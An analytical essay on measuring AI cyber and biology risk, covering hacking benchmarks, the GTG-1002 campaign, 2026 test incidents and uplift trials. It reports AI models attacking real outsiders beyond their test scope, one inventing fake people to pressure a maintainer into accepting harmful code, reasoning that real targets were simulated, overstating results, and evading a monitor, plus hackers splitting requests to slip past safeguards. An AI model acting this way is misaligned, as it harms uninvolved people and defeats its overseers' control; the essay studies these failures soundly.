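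Astra's other results on the new set cannot have come from memory. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and during the test it found and exploited two zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Astra could therefore find new flaws, even though the original benchmark greatly overstated how reliably it could exploit recent ones.

The target determines which score is the better guide to real attacks. A company that installs updates immediately is mainly at risk from new flaws, so the 39% score is the better guide for it. Many companies leave known flaws open for months, and an attacker who remembers how to exploit those flaws is as dangerous as one who works it out from scratch. A score inflated by memory may therefore be a fair measure of the threat to an unpatched server, even though it is not a valid measure of reasoning about unfamiliar code.

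Tests on current software avoid this difficulty because nobody can have published the answer for a flaw that hasn't been found. The security company Irregular ran such tests with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted vulnerabilities. Some require the model to find a new flaw, others to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's finds included a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program that would let an attacker on the network run commands on the server.

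Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The predictions were evidently a poor guide to what would be difficult for a model. Experts' judgments of how hard real systems would be to attack may likewise be a poor basis for estimating the danger to those systems.

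Irregular also gave both models 22 shorter tasks on separate skills. Average success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra, and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from 85% to 100%. Average success at evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. A range without defenders doesn't test evasion, so its scores would have reflected all of the improvement but missed the weakness at evading detection. Success on short tasks can also reveal little about performance on long ones. Sol averaged 94% on the short network attack tasks but failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

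In one of Irregular's tests, Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which keeps an attack on a web page away from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary installation, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, including the escape. Irregular nevertheless concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. These results may not conflict, because the two companies tested different targets in different ways and "hardened" does not always mean the same thing.

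OpenAI uses such evidence to decide how much protection a model needs. In September 2026 it gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI said in December that the Zero Energy results supported the rating. They support it only partly, because the models began with network access and a router error let them avoid the outer defences, so it is doubtful that they carried out an attack from start to finish. But the first ability alone would be enough for the rating, and OpenAI had already based it on other tests.

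### A trial on a working platform

AISI has also tried models on a system that nobody had designed as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week trial on a copy of the cloud platform that AISI's own researchers use. The copy contained no real data, but it had the same defences as the live platform, and any weakness in one would also exist in the other. The attacker was assumed to have an ordinary researcher's access, and its goal was to reach other people's data or gain powers it should not have.

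The staff tried three approaches with several leading models. They had a model review the platform's source code for problems, let a model attack the copy of the platform by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model's attack and approve every action. Both kinds of attack found a previously unknown flaw in how the platform separated users. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could access other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. One model found all five steps for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens.

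This is useful evidence that an ability seen on ranges carries over to at least one real system, because the models again had to combine several weaknesses that individually looked harmless. AISI did not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown and can't be compared with those from the ranges. The trial also covered only one platform, from an organisation that pays close attention to AI attackers. Its security may be better than average, though a research platform that changes often may also have more mistakes than most.

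Scoring is harder on a real system than on a range, where the evaluators know the answer in advance. On the real system, an experienced engineer had to check every claim. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere. Counting the reports as successes would have greatly overrated the models. Reading the source code also ended up taking the most staff time, although it was the easiest approach to start.

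In the trial, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the models' activity, but a more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI did not test whether its staff would have reacted in time to stop the attack. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which works on the security of British government departments, collaborated with AISI on a similar trial, described in the Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

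### Errors in both directions

Testing a model on a weakly defended range overstates the danger it poses to real companies, and limiting its resources during the test understates its capability. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different estimates. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It could probably have done better on that range with more resources, but it would probably have done worse against a company with an alert security team.

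Token budgets show how large the second error can be. For its shorter tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt and uses simple tools. With that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the limit. On Zero Energy, the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap at that figure would have cut its twelve successes to about six.

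AISI knows that its limit understates what models can do and keeps it deliberately. It uses the short tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the figure. The limit makes models comparable over time but lowers each score, so the results are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a model could do today for an attacker with money.

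Larger budgets are only one way to get more out of a model. Zorz reports that, according to AISI, better supporting software or a person steering the model could also have improved the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the downloadable models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Real attackers can spend months improving a model's results, and those who succeed can share what they learn.

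Whether an attacker can try again also affects how a range score translates to the field. After a failed run, the evaluators restore the range to its original state. Suppose that each attempt on a real network succeeds with probability *s*, and that after each failure the defenders shut the attacker out for good with probability *d*. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

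*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

With *s* at 30%, the formula gives 100% if the defenders never notice a failure, 46% if they notice half of them, and 30% if they notice every one. A score of 3 in 10 is compatible with all three results. The formula overestimates the attacker's chances, because it ignores defenders who catch an intruder during an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

It is harder to say whether disabling safeguards makes a test overstate or understate the danger. Testing without them is the right way to find out what a model can do, but most people who want to misuse it will encounter them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate monitoring adds further protection. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights, and AISI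 found in mid-2026 that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. A test without safeguards may therefore overstate the danger from a newly released closed model but fairly predict what anyone could run some months later.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This counts against treating those scores as a forecast of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because the outcome also depended on the model's safeguards, the defences of real companies and the number of people who tried to use the model for attacks.

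## AI systems outside the test, 2025 and 2026

Evidence about what AI models do to real networks comes from people who have used models to attack organisations, and from models that attacked outsiders by mistake during a test. These attacks allow a rough comparison with scores from simulated networks, though nobody arranged them for that purpose. The accidents also made researchers ask whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested.

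### A spying campaign in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and reported that the hackers got into a small number of their targets. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a commentary on the report, describes this as the first publicly documented state-backed campaign with a leading AI model as a main operator. People set the objectives and rough limits, and the model scouted targets, exploited weaknesses, moved through networks and collected data, using well-known open-source penetration-testing tools.

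Test scores gave little warning of this. On AISI's 32-step range, even Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after the campaign, averaged only 16 steps, and no model completed all 32 until April 2026. Models were also improving quickly, so scores from early 2025 may have been out of date by the time of the campaign. According to AISI, no model could solve its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

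Even if a model could not yet take over a company's network by itself, as one would have predicted from the range scores, the hackers needed less than that. People could step in when the model went wrong, and spies can steal useful data without controlling a whole network. The hackers also had about thirty targets. If they had an independent 5% chance of getting into each one, they would have had a 79% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰).

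The model regularly overstated what it had achieved, reporting access it did not have or presenting public information as an important find. People had to check its claims, which slowed the campaign. Completion rates on a range don't include the time spent on this checking, which AISI's staff also had to do when they tested models on their own cloud platform.

The hackers avoided the model's safeguards by splitting the campaign into thousands of small requests that each looked like ordinary security work. A test that counts how many harmful requests a model refuses cannot measure this weakness if no single request is recognisably harmful.

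One campaign is not enough to estimate how common such attacks are. Anthropic sees only how people use its own models. Irregular points out that hackers could spread their work over several AI providers, each of which would see only a harmless-looking fragment. Irregular sells simulations of such attacks, which gives it an interest in warning about them. Only campaigns that somebody notices become public, and they may be clumsier than the rest. Still, if Anthropic's attribution is right, the campaign showed that a state was willing to try such an attack, which no range can show.

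### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that models in security tests had attacked systems unrelated to the tests. The AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In OpenAI's best-known case, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. In September, OpenAI published notices about two more incidents involving other outside sites. According to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI staff took weeks to realise that a group of models had strayed from a test of their hacking skills.

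Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, across seven runs in total. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it reached | Consequences |
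|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A public software repository, and through it a security company's live database | 15 outside machines installed a harmful package, which the repository removed within an hour |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
| An unreleased research model | An unrelated outside organisation | The model downloaded files, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
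| An early version of Opus 4.6 | An unrelated outside system | The model changed settings and read one person's personal information |

UK AISI's incident began differently, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted two ranges. In 10 of these runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

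Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the two models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. Some of the nine runs may therefore have included unsanctioned actions only because an earlier run did.

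AISI's overall rate, 10 runs in 122, is also far higher than Anthropic's, which was one run in about 23,500. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the fourth incident again but nothing else as serious.

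Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Many of Anthropic's models may never have found a working connection, and UK AISI counted actions less serious than a break-in. AISI's task was also hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI notes that the faulty instructions explain only part of the behavior, because the model acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

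Commentators disagreed about where the fault lay. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that the institute had accidentally attacked other companies, which puts the responsibility on the tester. Anthropic's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), also focused on the testing and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In its September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic also blamed its models for biased reasoning and recklessness. These judgements are compatible, because closing the internet connection would have prevented the incidents without changing how the models behave when they have one.

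### Real targets, but not typical ones

The accidents confirm that some of the skills measured on ranges work outside them. Models got into real systems, used credentials they came across and, in Anthropic's incidents, kept working for 10 to 34 hours. Nobody had simplified these systems for a test or planted a route through them.

The accidents do not show how often such attacks would succeed. The models moved from one possible target to the next, and the incident reports concentrate on the ones they managed to enter. Estimating the success rate would require a count of every system that a model tried and failed to enter. The 15 machines that installed the harmful package are an especially unrepresentative sample. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to see whether it is dangerous, so these installations are not evidence that an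 ordinary company would have installed the package.

In AISI's incident, people provided some of the defence. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public grew suspicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The ranges described earlier include no such people, so a model's score there does not measure how well its deceptions work on people.

Unlike malicious users, the models were trying to finish an exercise, and some showed reluctance. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it going. A criminal with the same access would probably have sold or used the stolen data, so the damage in these incidents is a poor guide to how much misuse would cause. But no user had asked the models to attack these particular people, and tests of misuse do not cover the risk of unrequested attacks.

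An ordinary capability test does not measure the attempt rate. Here, however, the organisers had decided only that the models would attack a simulated network, and the models extended the attack to outsiders on their own. AISI's figure of 9 runs in 43 is therefore evidence of how often Mythos 5 attempts to attack outsiders when it has been told to hack something, the task is very hard and its safeguards are off.

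UK AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models in that configuration. Some customers, however, have access to something closer to it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and supplies it without the safety filters of its public counterpart, Fable 5.

Anthropic tested whether those filters would have stopped its own incidents. They would have blocked the three it examined in depth almost as soon as the model read its instructions, because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. The GTG-1002 hackers had concealed that they were hacking, so this result shows that the filters would stop a similar accident, but not that they would stop a disguised campaign. Anthropic also found that the filters flagged more than 40% of the model's turns when given only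 its actions, which is somewhat better evidence that they would stop such a campaign.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's work afterwards, did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results.

None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had predicted the incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real, but it has since added one. AISI is restricting internet access in its ranges and introducing monitoring that can stop a run in progress. These changes make the tests safer, but restricting access also gives evaluators fewer chances to see what a model would do on an open network.

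### Telling the model that the target is real

A test can overstate the danger a model poses if the model believes that the people and computers around it are simulated, because it may then do things that it would not do to real ones. Researchers call this belief simulation awareness. A test of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, can understate the danger if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In the accidents, the models' surroundings were real, but Mythos 5 kept writing that they were simulated.

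Anthropic at first accepted such statements. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from what the model had written.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the worst of AISI's runs from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its harmful code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25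 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In each replay, the model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to its commands.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications, so its true rate under those conditions is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The model could still take in the information. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

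Mythos 5 continued its attack much less often, in only 3 of 25 replays, when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. The order evidently affected its behavior far more than the fact that its victim was real. Three attacks after a direct prohibition are still a serious failure, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in the user's instructions, not in a summary.

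Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's other incident, involving the software repository, had a partly different result. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real, but did not significantly change what it did. After a single unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system, the model abandoned its original route every time. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

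The position of the information may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if three turns of the model's own work followed it. AISI put its clarifications in a summary at the start of a long continuation, so their effect may have worn off. Consistent with this, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as the task went on. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

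Both studies are evidence against the simplest explanation of the attacks, that the model made an honest mistake because the evidence was confusing. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident, one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions.

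AISI's researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because every error favoured finishing the task.

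It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 recognized at the time that its actions were wrong. Anthropic found faint signs of unexpressed doubt in the model's internal activity but considers them inconclusive. The model's answers to Anthropic's questions also varied with the wording. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

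AISI's finding about other models also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often answered yes when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, and attacked anyway. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to disregard misbehaviour just because a model says that its surroundings are fake. Models said the same thing while they were attacking real people, and OpenAI has found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its agents' ordinary internal work. If models also say this outside tests, evaluators cannot infer from it that the misbehaviour would occur only in tests.

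### Why newer models attacked less

The replays all started from one run, so AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges with different targets. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far the model went in attacking people outside the challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not attack.

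| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

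Two of the models never attempted delivery, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly predicted that an attack would fail, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have attempted one. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of working memory before finishing 153 of its 200 runs. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of these runs but took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of AISI's original ones. The simulated challenges all began with failure, which may have encouraged attacks.

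Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than it did, while OpenAI's attacked more often with each new version. The OpenAI trend is difficult to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models may have attacked less because they had learned to respect limits, or because they had learned to recognise a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

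Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. While training Mythos 5, it left out a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. Later it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the version from which both had developed. But Anthropic also measured this in simulated scenarios, and a model trained on impossible tasks may simply have become better at spotting them.

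Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in almost every run for evaluation awareness to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 would then have attacked in about 61% of the runs in which it suspected nothing (0.60 ÷ 0.98). If Opus 5 were equally willing to attack when it suspected nothing, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to have an overall attack rate of 1% (1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.61). If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, its attack rate in the others would be 5%, still far below that of Mythos 5. However, counting the suspicions in a model's reasoning can't settle the matter, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

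In Anthropic's own version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was also the worst of the three in AISI's test, but the rates for the newer models were many times higher in Anthropic's. The two tests counted different actions, and in Anthropic's an AI system adjusted each scenario to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also took severe actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Neither set of percentages can be used to estimate how often the models would attack in ordinary use.

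Anthropic and AISI disagree less about the two explanations than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests. AISI's researchers argue only that they cannot confidently credit better alignment, and Anthropic also warns that its results may not hold outside a simulation. Both organisations have arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents.

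An experiment could separate the explanations by varying training and awareness independently. Anthropic could put two versions of one model, with and without the extra exercises, through the same scenarios, adding hints of a test to half the runs. If training is responsible, the version with the exercises should attack less even when neither version suspects a test. If awareness is responsible, the two versions should behave alike in those runs, and hints should make both more cautious. The researchers would have to control the hints, because if they only compared runs with and without signs of suspicion, they might be comparing unconvincing scenarios with convincing ones.

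Simulation awareness would still complicate the result. Evaluators could reduce it by setting up a real software project on the public internet, with a maintainer who had agreed to take part, and blocking the model's access to everything else. A model that concluded the project was real would then be right, and if it attacked the project anyway, flaws in a simulation could not explain the attack.

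## People with and without AI help

In most of the 2026 incidents, models acted by themselves. Many would-be attackers would instead use a model as an adviser, and how much it helps depends on them as well as on the model. Uplift trials measure this help directly. If the organisers assign the AI at random and otherwise treat both groups alike, only the AI or chance can explain a difference between the groups. RAND has run two such experiments, one on planning biological attacks and one on hacking, and the non-profit Active Site has run one on laboratory work. None of the three found a significant difference on its main measure, but for partly different reasons.

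### Plans scored by experts

In the summer of 2023, RAND asked teams of researchers to play terrorists and plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 main teams of three people. Ideally, each had a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams played four kinds of attacker, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each kind, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

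Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to discuss disagreements before submitting final scores. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological score by the operational score and took the square root, so that strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, less than the 3 that a plan with two 3s gets.

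Plans from teams with chatbots scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without them scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The chatbots may therefore have raised the average score by as much as 0.8, to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale still describes a plan with multiple flaws. The exercise is fairly good evidence that these chatbots did not turn poor plans into good ones, but weak evidence that they did not help at all.

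Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They said it could have detected a change of about one point, but a real effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. They thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but the published scores suggest it would take at least 16 times as many teams.

The comparison group had only four teams, so a single team could change the result. One team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score of the four. If that scenario were excluded, the teams with chatbots would have trailed by 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

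RAND also gave chatbots to three extra teams with different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among the 15 teams. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and got the highest score, 5.24. Judging by the chat logs, it did well mainly because it read the scientific literature carefully, so its score is weak evidence that skilled users get far more out of a chatbot. The team also finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a typical reduction, it would have come second.

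Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so the experts' scores resemble an umpire's rulings in a wargame. As in the SIGMA games, adding more teams would not have revealed a mistake that all the experts shared. Scoring plans also misses help that a chatbot could give later, for instance to someone whose experiment has just failed. The scores can also overstate the chatbot's help, because a team with a better plan may still be unable to carry it out. Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning.

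Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, when it had tested only whether they help people write a plan. The report's conclusions are more cautious than that. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results could not rule out a risk, and that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful. They also had not tested models without safeguards, and one of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet.

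They also argued that biological attacks are hard in any case, since only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon. That is about 0.02%, not the 0.0001% printed in the report. Such attacks may be rare because they are difficult, and also because few terrorists have wanted to try.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site directly tested whether people could carry out laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety filters off. From June to August 2025 they worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together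 modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in that is not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. This prevented them from choosing an outcome after seeing the results. Some wargames seem to have predicted events because people later pick out the parts that came true.

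Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual success rate without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

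Other people had been too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters may have been right that AI would double the success rate, because their ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's confidence interval. But they overestimated how many more novices would succeed under these conditions. They forecast a gain of 15 percentage points, while the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 points.

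Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well can put their group ahead at many steps.

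Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

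### High scores on paper

Written tests from the same period suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR article by a co-author of the trial (2026). In another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered written questions and did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an article comparing the two trials. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and some participants had experience testing language models, which real novices would not have.

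One explanation for the gap is that some laboratory work depends on practical skill in handling materials and judging by eye. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. But Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for the same reason, and far more beginners succeeded at it than the researchers had predicted.

Bad advice from the chatbots also explains part of the gap. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio analysed the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They concentrated on a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had completed the task, which suggested a success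 rate of 21% for the practical part. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the practical success rate may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who did choose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the end of this task was the only one of the 22 monitored steps where the AI group fell behind.

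The participants may also have used the chatbots badly. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may miss a wrong answer that an expert would catch. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a chatbot. However, people who used the chatbots more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

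Motivation may also matter. Active Site paid participants by the hour and gave them a bonus at the end, whereas a terrorist might be far more determined. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the difference in cell culture was larger (80% succeeded with AI and 63% without), but the other tasks still showed no significant difference. Poor attendance therefore explains little of the result. Greater determination would presumably help people without AI too, so it would increase the uplift only if determined people also benefited more from the chatbots.

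A trial longer than eight weeks could have found more uplift or less. If AI helps people past the early steps but they need more than eight weeks to finish, a longer trial would have found more. The progress through intermediate steps fits this explanation. If AI only makes people faster, those without it would catch up in a longer trial and the difference would shrink, which fits the six-day lead in cell culture.

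Other conditions made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show that they could make a virus on their own.

The METR article accepts that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people take time to learn to use a new model and others may later build tools that make it more useful. Its author therefore opposes relying on trials alone, but still thinks this one showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. The article also notes that the trial covered only novices. A model that barely helps a novice might be more useful to a trained biologist, who can recognise bad advice, but trials with experts would be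 much harder to organise.

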